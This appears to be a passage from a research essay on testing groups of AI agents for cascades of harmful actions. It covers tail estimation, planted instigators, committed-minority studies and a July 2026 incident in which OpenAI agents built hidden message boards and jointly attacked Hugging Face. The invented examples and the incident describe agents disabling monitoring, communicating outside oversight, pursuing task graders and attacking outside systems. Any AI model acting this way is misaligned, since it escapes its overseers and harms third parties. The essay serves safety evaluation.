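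A forecast of the worst context also differs from an estimate of p, which is an average across contexts. Without any extrapolation, the ten contexts with the highest probabilities contribute enough to that average for 100,000 agents to include about eight that act first. The worst context becomes important when an operator reuses it. If ten agents all worked in a context with a join probability of 28 percent, about three would be expected to act, which might be enough to start a cascade.

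### Values that pile up at a limit

Extrapolating from directly measured thresholds would not reliably show how many agents are instigators, whose threshold is zero. Their number need not follow from the rest of the distribution, even if a smooth curve fits the thresholds of 2, 3 and 5 percent. Join probabilities avoid this problem by distinguishing between contexts in which an agent acts alone often, rarely or almost never. They can still cluster near 100 percent if some instruction makes agents act every time.

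*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how scores piling up near a maximum can distort a fit. Zhou scored the toxicity of 30,000 completions from each of four models with a classifier whose scores cannot exceed 1. At one cut-off, the tails appeared very heavy. At a higher one, the estimate of ξ for Mistral-Nemo fell to about −1, because 14 percent of the scores beyond the cut-off were above 0.9. When Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale, log(s/(1 − s)), the tails of all four models were light. A formal test of fit had rejected the original curve for three of the four models, so in this case a standard check exposed the problem.

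The same test can also pass an unreliable fit. In Zhou's pilot with 2,000 prompts, disturbing a model's input appeared to raise ξ by 0.28, and every fit passed. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot had only 100 values beyond the cut-off, and Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 such values for each model.

Another apparent difference between two models appeared at only one of five cut-offs. Zhou recommends choosing the cut-off and sample size in advance and reporting the estimate across a range of cut-offs. Agent testers can also check the method directly by using a random 100 of 1,000 contexts to forecast the worst of the 1,000, then comparing the forecast with the other 900. Repeating this with different random splits would show whether the tail regularly bends away from the line.

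### A group that the fitted tail does not show

All of these checks use only the contexts in the sample. Suppose that, in the invented example, one context in 10,000 contains an unusual instruction to shut down anything that slows the job, and that agents given this instruction disable the monitoring tool 90 percent of the time. There is about a 90 percent chance that none of the 1,000 tested contexts will contain the instruction. The line, the test of fit and the random splits will then look the same as if the instruction did not exist. Yet a deployment of 100,000 agents would include about ten with the instruction, and about nine of them would disable the tool.

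Schwarzer and Niekum built a case like this by giving a small model a secret password and scoring attempts to extract it. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32 percent of the attempts, so a test set of 44 usually had none and a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. The forecasts came out too low, as they intended. They point out that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common inputs can succeed.

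They found the same direction of error on real prompts. Using messages marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations, they forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Either a missing group or a single population with a heavier tail than the line assumes could cause this.

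These results may differ from Jones and colleagues' because of the queries. They generated the queries for each topic by giving one model one set of instructions, while real users write for many different reasons. An operator's contexts are probably more like real users' queries, so the less favorable result is the better guide.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model to make its tail easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment and 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps. However, the training sets contained the same rare kinds of input as the later tests. The method can therefore make a known group fit the forecast, but there is no evidence that it works for a group nobody has thought of. Training also changes the model, so its thresholds would need testing again.

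To find an unknown group, a tester has to look outside the ordinary sample. One way is to list the unusual instructions in an operator's records and test each one separately. Another is to search for inputs that produce extreme behavior. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that estimates how likely a behavior is while mapping the kinds of prompt where it is most severe, without access to the model's internals. Even after such a search, a tester can't be sure that no undiscovered group remains.

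The zero-event bound requires no assumption about the shape of the tail, but under this bound a group of contexts missing from the 1,000 tested could still make up about 300 of the 100,000 in deployment. A line that fits the tested contexts well does not lower that figure.

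## Testing whole groups and planting early movers

A tester can plant an instigator by scripting an agent to take the harmful action, then watch whether the other agents follow. This shows what an instigator would set off without the tester having to find a natural one. Ordinary tests of single agents then only have to put an upper limit on how often natural instigators occur.

### Splitting the risk in two

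Let p be the probability that an agent is an instigator, and let h be the probability that a large cascade follows when one instigator acts. If every instigator has its own independent chance of starting a cascade, the risk for a deployment of N agents is

1 − (1 − ph)^N,

or about Nph when the risk is small. An operator can tolerate a fairly large p if h is small, and the reverse.

Suppose an operator plans to deploy 10,000 agents and will accept a 1 percent risk of a cascade. The tester runs n₁ agents singly, with nobody else acting, and n₂ groups that each contain one planted instigator. No single agent acts, and no planted instigator starts a cascade. The upper bounds are then about 3.69/n₁ for p, the chance that an agent acts when nobody else does, and 3.69/n₂ for h, the chance that an instigator starts a cascade. Each bound has 97.5 percent confidence, which gives at least 95 percent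 confidence that both hold. To keep the risk to 1 percent, n₁ × n₂ must be at least about 13.5 million.

Many pairs of numbers satisfy this, and the pair that requires the least total effort splits it equally between the two kinds of test. The table shows that pair for three possible amounts of effort per planted run, measured in single-agent runs.

| Cost of one planted run | Single-agent tests | Planted runs | Total cost |
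|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36,800 | 368 | 73,600 |
| 1,000 | 116,000 | 116 | 233,000 |
| 10,000 | 368,000 | 37 | 736,000 |

Testing single agents alone would take 2.98 million runs, about 40 times the total in the first row.

That row relies on the assumption that testing 100 agents is enough to show whether a cascade would start among 10,000, which may not be true. If 1 agent in 1,000 would act after seeing one other do so, a group of 100 has only about a 9 percent chance of containing one, while a group of 10,000 would contain about ten. The first row suits a deployment divided into separate teams of 100 better than one in which every agent sees all the others.

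The saving also depends on the planted runs not producing cascades. If half of them do, h is about 50 percent, and the operator still needs roughly 1.5 million single-agent tests. Each planted run should use newly drawn contexts for the other agents.

### When several instigators appear

After 36,800 clean tests, p could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. A deployment of 10,000 agents would then contain one instigator on average, and two or more about 26 percent of the time. If two instigators acting together always set off a cascade, the true risk would be at least 26 percent, even though every run with one planted instigator was clean. The formula leaves out this risk because it includes only each instigator's separate chance of starting a cascade.

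The tester can fix this by planting more instigators. If deployments have one natural instigator on average, only about 0.37 percent would have five or more. Suppose the tester plants four instigators in each of the 368 groups and again sees no cascade. The chance of a cascade with four is then at most about 1 percent. If fewer instigators are never more dangerous than four, the same limit applies to deployments with one, two or three. About 63 percent of deployments have one to four instigators, so the overall risk is at most 0.63 × 1 percent plus 0.37 percent, or almost exactly 1 percent.

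Planting four agents takes no more effort than planting one, but a clean result is harder to get because four are more likely to start a cascade. An operator needs that clean result before assuming that the required number, r, is 5. If some planted runs produce cascades, the tester can repeat them with one, two and three planted agents to find the smallest number that starts a cascade.

### Committed minorities among people

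Social scientists have used planted agents to find how large a minority must be to change what a group does. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members paired off at random and typed a name for a face in a photograph. Both partners earned 10 cents if their names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't.

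Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters' confederates then began to type a different name and kept using it throughout. In five groups the confederates made up 21 percent of the members or less, and on average only 6 percent of the ordinary members in those groups were using the new name at the end. In each of the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent, and they won over most of the ordinary members. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

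Ten groups are a small sample for locating a tipping point. Even if all five failures had involved minorities of the same size, they would be compatible with a success rate of up to 45 percent at that size. Centola and colleagues rely partly on a model in which each person uses the name they have seen most often in about their last 12 interactions. In the model, the critical share is 24.2 percent for groups of 1,000 or more.

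The researchers do not present 25 percent as a universal figure, and the threshold varies widely in their supplementary simulations. A minority must exceed 10 percent to change the minds of simulated people who remember only their last four interactions, and must reach about 40 percent if they remember 100. If the new name pays twice as much as the old one, less than 10 percent is enough. A built-in preference for the harmful action could similarly lower the threshold for AI agents.

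Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, also credit James Andreoni and two colleagues with showing in 2021 that measurable features of a group can predict its tipping point. This is encouraging for testers, who may be able to measure a few features instead of searching for every group's tipping point.

The length of a run also matters. In simulations by Shymanski and colleagues, the committed agents moved around a network, and in many settings they always won over everyone if the run lasted long enough. An hour-long test with planted agents is therefore weak evidence of what will happen in a month-long deployment.

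### Committed minorities among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) adapted the naming game for language models. Two agents at a time each chose one of two letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 otherwise. Each agent saw its last few interactions, but the prompt did not mention a larger group. The experimenters started each group of 24 or 48 agents in full agreement on one letter, then added agents that always chose the other.

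The critical share of committed agents ranged from 2 percent for Llama 3 70B, which is one agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent for Llama 2 70B. The critical share also depended on which letter the group had settled on, because each model's agents kept one letter more easily than the other. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents abandoned the weaker letter even with no committed agents present. A tester therefore needs control runs without planted agents, or a cascade that would have happened anyway will appear to have been caused by the planted agent.

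A later study, *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), shows this dependence on the pair of options even more clearly. The researchers measured the critical share for every pair among eight emotion words, using a model of large populations built from four language models' responses. In one DeepSeek population, a 3 percent minority could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 percent. Some changes happened spontaneously, and others were impossible at any share.

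They also found that a minority too small to move a group directly from A to B can sometimes move it from A to C and then from C to B. Fewer than 10 percent of the routes through one intermediate word needed less total commitment than the direct change, but a test that plants only the final act would miss these shortcuts. For example, agents that ignore a colleague who disables a monitoring tool might copy one who mutes its alerts, and later be more willing to see the tool disabled.

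The position of the planted agents can matter as much as their number. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, using response probabilities taken from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. On a network where a few agents had far more neighbors than the rest, the median critical share was 3 percent when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 percent when they held random positions, and 35 percent when they held the least-connected positions.

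Most of the models were harder to tip in fully connected groups than in sparse networks. With Phi-4, the median share needed to displace the stronger word was 29 percent in a fully connected group and 13 percent when each agent had four neighbors. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with medians of 24 percent in the fully connected group and 31 percent in the sparse network. A tester should therefore reproduce the deployment's network and plant agents at its hubs as well as at random.

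Passaro and colleagues define the critical share as the smallest share that flips the group in at least half of 200 runs. An operator who tolerates a 1 percent risk needs to know the smaller share that flips it in 1 percent of runs. Two hundred runs are too few to establish that share, since even 200 runs without a flip are compatible with a flip rate of 1.5 percent. Flint and colleagues note in *Indirect tipping* that the critical share can vary substantially from run to run in small groups, so the gap between the two shares may be wide in those groups.

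### Groups that return to where they were

In these naming games, agents gain by matching their partners. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) offered no such reward in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, the preprint on nine models and 100 pairs of opinions that Dolan described. In one experiment, they added stubborn agents to a group of 50 ordinary ones and later removed the stubborn agents.

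With Gemma 3 27B and a pair of opinions about gender and biological sex, 35 stubborn agents changed the group's majority, and the change lasted after those agents left. With opinions about renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. The paper reports these numbers as 70 and 450 percent of the number of ordinary agents. They are 41 and 82 percent of the combined group, which is easier to compare with the other studies.

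The explanation is the S-shaped curve that relates an agent's choice to the current majority. If agents follow the majority strongly and have little bias toward either opinion, the group can settle on either one and stay there. If their bias is strong enough, the group has only one stable outcome and returns to it when the pressure ends. More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs tested on Gemma had two stable outcomes, compared with 60 percent for Gemini and 30 percent for ChatGPT.

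The same curve gives the critical share of stubborn agents, which is the share needed to tip the group. For a very large group with no bias, they must make up about 16 percent of the combined group when the majority force, β, is 2, and about 32 percent when it is 5. Agents that follow the majority more strongly are harder to tip because they stick more closely to the existing majority. Bias can have a larger effect. Suppose β is 2 and the model leans toward the stubborn agents' opinion as much as a 10-point lead for that opinion would push it. The critical share then falls from 16 to about 10 percent. A bias equivalent to a 27-point lead tips the group without any stubborn agents.

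Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, reached a different result. He measured how eight small models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, changed their stated confidence in a claim after hearing one other agent's view. He then used these measurements to simulate 10,000 agents, up to 10 percent of which stayed 95 percent confident that the claim was true throughout. These stubborn agents moved the group's average confidence by at most 15 percentage points, but they prevented agreement. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of runs that ended in agreement fell from 100 percent to zero.

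Part of that fall may come from Dhayalkar's definition of agreement, which was a standard deviation below 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the calculation includes the stubborn agents, a group with 10 percent of its agents fixed at 0.95 would fail this test even if all the others agreed perfectly on any value below 0.55. The finding that the stubborn agents barely moved the average is more secure. But he tried no share above 10 percent, and the other experiments often needed a larger share.

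*Network Topology Does Not Matter* also disagrees with Passaro and colleagues about networks. Dhayalkar found that the connections among agents explained almost none of the variation in where a group ended up. But the two studies measured different things. Dhayalkar varied the network while the share of stubborn agents stayed low, and measured average confidence. Passaro and colleagues looked for the share of committed agents that would overturn an established agreement, and chose which positions those agents held.

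A third possibility is a group that moves steadily without tipping. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a straight-line formula updates each agent's belief from what it hears. As the committed share rose from 5 to 40 percent, the majority's average opinion rose smoothly on every model. The formula guarantees this because, in Granovetter's terms, a straight line with a slope below 1 crosses the diagonal only once, so the group can settle at only one point. An S-shaped curve can cross the diagonal three times, and a slightly larger minority can then remove the crossing where the group had settled.

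So the experiments do not support a single critical share for AI agents, or even the assumption that every group has one. A reward for matching others does not explain the differences between groups either, since De Marzo and colleagues found lasting changes without it. A tester needs to know how agents respond to each other's harmful actions, which none of these studies measured. Their agents chose letters, words and opinions, and never had to weigh a real task against following another agent.

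### Planted agents and natural ones

A committed agent keeps pushing the same position, while a natural instigator might act once and stop. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that people often have something to lose by moving first, even when many others share their reasons for wanting change. A confederate under instructions can ignore that risk. A persistent planted agent may therefore lead a tester to overestimate h. However, the gender experiment with Gemma shows that a temporary push can have a lasting effect, so a tester should try both agents that act once and agents that keep acting.

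Planted runs can also underestimate the risk, because whatever prompts a natural instigator to act may also affect the agents around it. Suppose natural instigators appear only during system outages, which account for 1 percent of the time, and a planted instigator starts a cascade in half of all groups during an outage and never at other times. Planted runs spread evenly over time would put h at 0.5 percent, and 368 of them would have about a 16 percent chance of containing no cascade. But whenever a natural instigator appears, the chance of a cascade is 50 percent, so multiplying p by the average h would underestimate the risk by a factor of 100.

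The tester can reduce this error by planting instigators under the conditions in which natural ones seem most likely, with the whole group facing the same outage, deadline or faulty tool. The value of h must be the one that applies when instigators are present, not the average over all conditions.

The planted agent's wording also matters. A message that says only "I have disabled the monitoring tool" could persuade fewer agents than one that explains why the tool was slowing everyone down. If single-agent tests have found a natural instigator, the tester can replay its messages in many groups. Otherwise, the closest available text may come from an agent that acted after seeing a few others do so, although its reasons could differ.

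### Testing groups in pools

Laboratories sometimes pool blood samples from many people and test the pool once. If the pool tests negative, everyone in it is negative, so only people in positive pools need individual tests. A tester can do the same with AI agents by running 100 of them on one system and checking at the end whether any of them has disabled the monitoring tool.

With p at 1 in 10,000, about 1 percent of pools of 100 agents will be positive. Screening 30,000 agents then takes about 600 checks instead of 30,000, with 300 for the pools and about 300 for the individual agents in the three or so positive pools. But the tester still has to run all 30,000 agents. Pooling saves blood laboratories money because the test is the expensive part. For AI agents, it helps when examining a run costs more than producing it, for example when a person has to read the transcript.

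A tester can count the agents in such a pool as 100 separate tests only if the agents can't see each other, because one agent's caution might otherwise influence the rest. If they can interact, the pool is one test of the whole group, and the zero-event bound applies to groups instead of agents.

A large advantage of testing whole groups is that nobody has to know p, h or r. If the tester runs about 298 complete copies of the planned deployment, each with freshly drawn contexts, and none produces a cascade, the risk of a cascade is at most 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. With 10,000 agents per group, this takes 2.98 million agent runs, the same number as testing agents singly when r is 1, but it removes most of the assumptions about how agents influence one another.

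Testing smaller groups would take fewer resources, but the results may not apply to larger ones. Flint and colleagues found that interaction can amplify a model's individual bias, reverse it or create one that single agents lack, and that the effect does not change in proportion to the number of agents. Passaro and colleagues describe two pairs of words on which small, fully connected groups of Llama agents agree, while groups above a certain size never do. Tests on a hundred pools of 100 agents could therefore miss a cascade that would occur in one group of 10,000, or show one that would not.

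*Indirect tipping* finds that as a population grows, the critical share may rise or fall at first but eventually settles at a stable value. A tester could run groups of 30, 100, 300 and 1,000, and use a smaller size to represent the deployment only if the results have stopped changing. The experiments involved choosing words, so the critical share for a harmful action could settle at a quite different group size.

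### Splitting a cascade by size

When cascades are rare even after the tester plants an instigator, the tester can apply multilevel splitting to the whole group, defining each level by how many agents are acting. Power failures also spread from one component to others, and Kim, Bucklew and Dobson (2013), in *Splitting Method for Speedy Simulation of Cascading Blackouts*, used splitting to find the probability distribution of blackout sizes efficiently.

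Suppose a tester of AI agents plants one instigator at the start of every run and sets levels at 3, 10, 30 and 100 agents acting. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Share of runs that complete it |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 3 acting | 20% |
| From 3 to 10 | 20% |
| From 10 to 30 | 25% |
| From 30 to 100 | 50% |

Multiplying the shares gives an h of 0.5 percent. Estimating h with a relative standard error of 10 percent would take about 19,900 complete planted runs. With splitting, it would take about 1,200 partial runs at each of the four levels, or 4,800 in total, if the copies soon behave independently.

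Splitting can also make a clean result more informative. Suppose none of the 1,200 copies that start with ten agents acting reaches 30. The chance of passing that step is then at most about 0.25 percent. Since only 4 percent of planted runs reach ten, h is at most about 1 in 10,000. The tester used 3,600 partial runs to get this bound, and would have needed about 30,000 complete planted runs, all clean, to get it without splitting. The calculation treats the 4 percent as exact, so a careful tester would raise the bound a little.

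A single agent might skip the expected steps and act at once, but a cascade cannot skip levels based on the number of agents acting. One that ends with 100 agents acting must have had at least 3, at least 10 and at least 30 acting at some point, even if many of them acted together. If agents can stop acting, the tester should record the highest number reached, because some of Whitney's simulated cascades shrank before they took off.

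The number of agents acting is still an imperfect guide to what happens next. Ten agents with few neighbors may influence no one else, while ten at the hubs of a network may be close to setting off all the others. If only a few runs reach ten, all 1,200 copies come from those runs and may stall in the same way. *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems* (2016) warns that splitting needs careful tuning and may still take a huge number of samples when a system has many possible states. A group of AI agents, each with its own files and conversation, has far more states than any tester could list.

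## What the July 2026 OpenAI incident can and cannot tell us

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents in an internal test at OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had planted an instigator. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but before the attack some found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

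*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces how participation spread. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI examining its records. OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident.

| Time (UTC) | Participation |
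|---|---|
| July 7, about 21:00 | The first agents in the records start work |
| July 8, about 17:00 | Some agents are using an early message board |
| July 8, about 23:00 | One agent posts the first message on what becomes the main board |
| Three hours later | 53 agents have posted |
| Six hours later | 76 agents have posted |
| July 11, early morning | About 20 percent of the agents on the board are taking part in the attack |
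| July 11, afternoon | Over 90 percent are taking part |
| July 13 | About 1,200 agents have used the board since it began, and about 700 have joined the attack |

The main board gained 52 new posters in its first three hours and 23 in the next three. Much of the later growth came after OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11, so the rising total alone is not evidence that agents were copying one another.

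Of the 533 agents that had been on the unsanctioned message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined, although some took part only briefly. That rate does not apply to ordinary agents, because all 533 had already found and used the board. Wijk and colleagues give the number of agents launched only as tens of thousands, and OpenAI redacted some quantities. If 30,000 were launched, about 2.3 percent of them joined the attack.

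The 533 decisions are also not independent, because about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on one internal research model and all the agents read the same board. If the correlation between their decisions was 0.5, the 533 decisions provide about as much information as two independent ones. The incident is therefore closer to a single test of a whole group than to 533 separate tests.

### Would testing have found the founder?

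Suppose OpenAI launched 30,000 agents and only one of them would have founded a board. The tail probability for founding is then 1 in 30,000. A tester who had run 1,000 agents beforehand would have had about a 3 percent chance of finding a founder. To have a 95 percent chance, the tester would have had to run about 90,000 agents, three times as many as the assumed launch.

But one founder is a minimum, and founders were probably more common than this. Once a board exists, an agent that would have founded one can join it instead, and then it appears in the records as a follower.

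The timeline already contains a second independent founder, since the agent that founded the main board did not know about the board that others had been using for five or six hours. Similarly, on July 9, one agent set up a personal mailbox on the main board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent introduced mailboxes again, and Wijk and colleagues believe it had not copied the idea. If it had seen the first mailbox, it would have looked like an imitator.

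An agent about to start a board in the shared store would probably have found the main one there first, so most potential founders should be among the 1,200 agents that used it. This makes 1,200 a rough upper limit on the number of potential founders. The table, which again assumes 30,000 agents, shows how much the answer depends on how many of those 1,200 would have started a board if they had found none.

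| Potential founders | Rate | Chance that 1,000 tests find one | Tests for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 30,000 | 3% | 90,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 15,000 | 6% | 45,000 |
| 12 (1 percent of participants) | 1 in 2,500 | 33% | 7,500 |
| 120 (10 percent of participants) | 1 in 250 | 98% | 750 |

A better estimate would divide the number of boards founded by the total time agents worked before discovering a board. That requires records of the agents that never discovered one. Wijk and colleagues could not have made this calculation, because nearly all the transcripts they received came from a search for agents that had interacted with the main board.

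The tests in the table would also have to resemble the original runs. The founder posted its first message about seven hours after discovering that it could write to the shared store. (OpenAI dates the first message-board entry to 16:01 on July 8, seven hours earlier than Wijk and colleagues do, and may be counting one of the founder's trial entries.) A one-hour test would have missed this agent. A test in an empty environment would have missed it too, because the founder decided to ask for help after noticing that other agents were using the same store. A test of founding would therefore need to include signs of other agents but no existing message board.

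### Boards before July

The calculation also treats the July founders as fresh draws from a population nobody had observed. OpenAI found that on May 12, during training, an agent had posted a message in the shared store asking for a file its task required. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and the notes gradually became a message board. On June 17, agents exchanged messages on a second copy of the store. OpenAI replaced the store on July 6, which erased the messages, but agents were communicating through the new one two days later.

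The internal model had trained while agents were using the earlier board. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official messaging tool, and it believes they extended this habit to improvised channels. In rare cases, training then reinforced the use of those channels. Thousands of copies may therefore have shared a willingness to found a board, and how often this model founds one is weak evidence of how often a model with a different training history would.

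It also means that a tester in early July did not need 90,000 new runs to learn that agents would do this. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board around May 26, and staff responding to a security alert on June 27 traced activity to another improvised board. OpenAI says the people in charge of incident response had not grasped the significance of these messages by early July. Searching existing records for early movers would have taken far less effort than waiting for one to appear in a new test.

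### Tasks that could not be solved

The first message on the main board came from an agent asking for help because it had concluded its task was impossible. Many other agents were in the same position. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. A task no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that had been solved.

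This suggests that low thresholds came largely from the agents' contexts, as well as from a disposition shared by copies of the model. Suppose that founding a board followed the same 47-to-1 pattern, that OpenAI spread the agents evenly over the tasks, and that the overall rate was 1 in 30,000. The rate would then be about 1 in 7,100 on unsolved tasks and 1 in 334,000 on the rest. A thousand tests would have had a 13 percent chance of finding a founder on unsolved tasks and a 0.3 percent chance on the rest. A tester who first removed the broken tasks, normally good practice, would have removed most of the risk from the sample.

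The effect of a task's difficulty is hard to separate from the effect of time. An agent with an impossible task keeps working after others have finished, so it has more time to look around. OpenAI reports that agents were more likely to use the board when their tasks were harder and when they reasoned more. Comparing agents after the same number of hours would show whether impossible tasks made them more willing to act or only gave them more opportunity.

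The instructions and software surrounding the task may matter even more. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the system prompt and supporting software of its commercial products. The company was assessing its own safeguards, and it measured attacks rather than the founding of boards. If the founding rate fell by as much, it would drop from 1 in 30,000 to less than 1 in 3 million, but confirming that would take about 9 million tests in which no agent founded a board.

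### Did agents follow the crowd or the information?

The rise from 20 to over 90 percent on July 11 began just after one agent had shown that a method of attack worked and another had posted a way to repeat it. The rise looks like a cascade, but perhaps each agent joined because the attack now looked useful, and would have done so even if no others had.

Agents' written reasoning gives some support to this second explanation. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons. Ninety-seven mentioned getting access to the program that would score their tasks, or information about it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

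However, none of the seven categories covered joining the attack because others had, although at least one agent gave that reason. It acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Agents may also be influenced by what other agents do without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues also did not have time to check the classification carefully. They relied for most of their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. They caught it making mistakes, and although they never noticed it lying about the records, they could not rule out that it had.

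Even if the stated reasons are accurate, they do not explain the timing. Agents had wanted information about the scoring program since the first night, and one had posted working Hugging Face credentials on July 10. Most still did not join until July 11, when the board showed both the useful finding and a growing number of participants. The finding and the number of participants could also have worked together. In Granovetter's account, thresholds depend on what someone expects to gain and lose by joining, so a finding that made the attack more promising would have lowered many thresholds at once. The agents already taking part might then have been enough to bring in the rest.

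Direct requests are a third possibility. Twenty-five of the 100 agents had received an assignment from another agent or taken a share of the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. A model that counts every participant equally would miss this agent's influence.

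The right test depends on why the behavior spread. If agents joined because many others already had, a cascade might need many early movers. If they joined because they learned something useful from another agent, one agent with a useful discovery could be enough. In that case, a test with a planted agent that only announced it was taking part would make the group look safer than it was.

### Data that would separate the explanations

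For each agent, an investigator would need to know when it first read the finding, how many participants it could see then, and whether and when it joined. If agents that read the finding when 30 others were taking part joined as readily as those that read it when there were 300, the number of participants probably had little effect on whether agents joined. Later readers would also have seen more findings, so the comparison would have to account for what else was on the board. Agents that saw the other participants before they saw the finding would be especially informative.

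The existing transcripts could support part of this analysis, because Wijk and colleagues matched many messages to the agents that wrote and read them. But the researchers had to estimate when each action happened. When they tested their method against about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 percent were within five minutes. The test drew disproportionately on parts of the transcripts where known times were close together, and they warn that estimates elsewhere could be off by hours. An error that large could reverse the apparent order in which an agent read the finding and joined the attack. Most transcripts also lack a little of the agent's activity, and together they cover just over 90 percent of what happened on the board.

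An experiment would give a clearer answer. A tester could recreate an agent's context from just before it decided and replace Hugging Face with a simulated service. The tester could then vary the finding and the number of participants separately, without giving any agent an assignment.

| What the agent sees | If only information matters | If only numbers matter |
|---|---|---|
| No finding, few participants | Rarely joins | Rarely joins |
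| Finding, few participants | Often joins | Rarely joins |
| No finding, many participants | Rarely joins | Often joins |
| Finding, many participants | Often joins | Often joins |

On July 11, many agents went from the first row to the last within hours. The two explanations make the same prediction for those two rows, but the middle rows would distinguish them. If the finding raised the join probability from 50 to 70 percent, about 90 independent runs per condition would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent with the same reliability would take about 2,300 runs per condition.

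The internal model behind 95 percent of the agents is no longer available for such an experiment. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol instead, but its join curve may differ from the internal model's.
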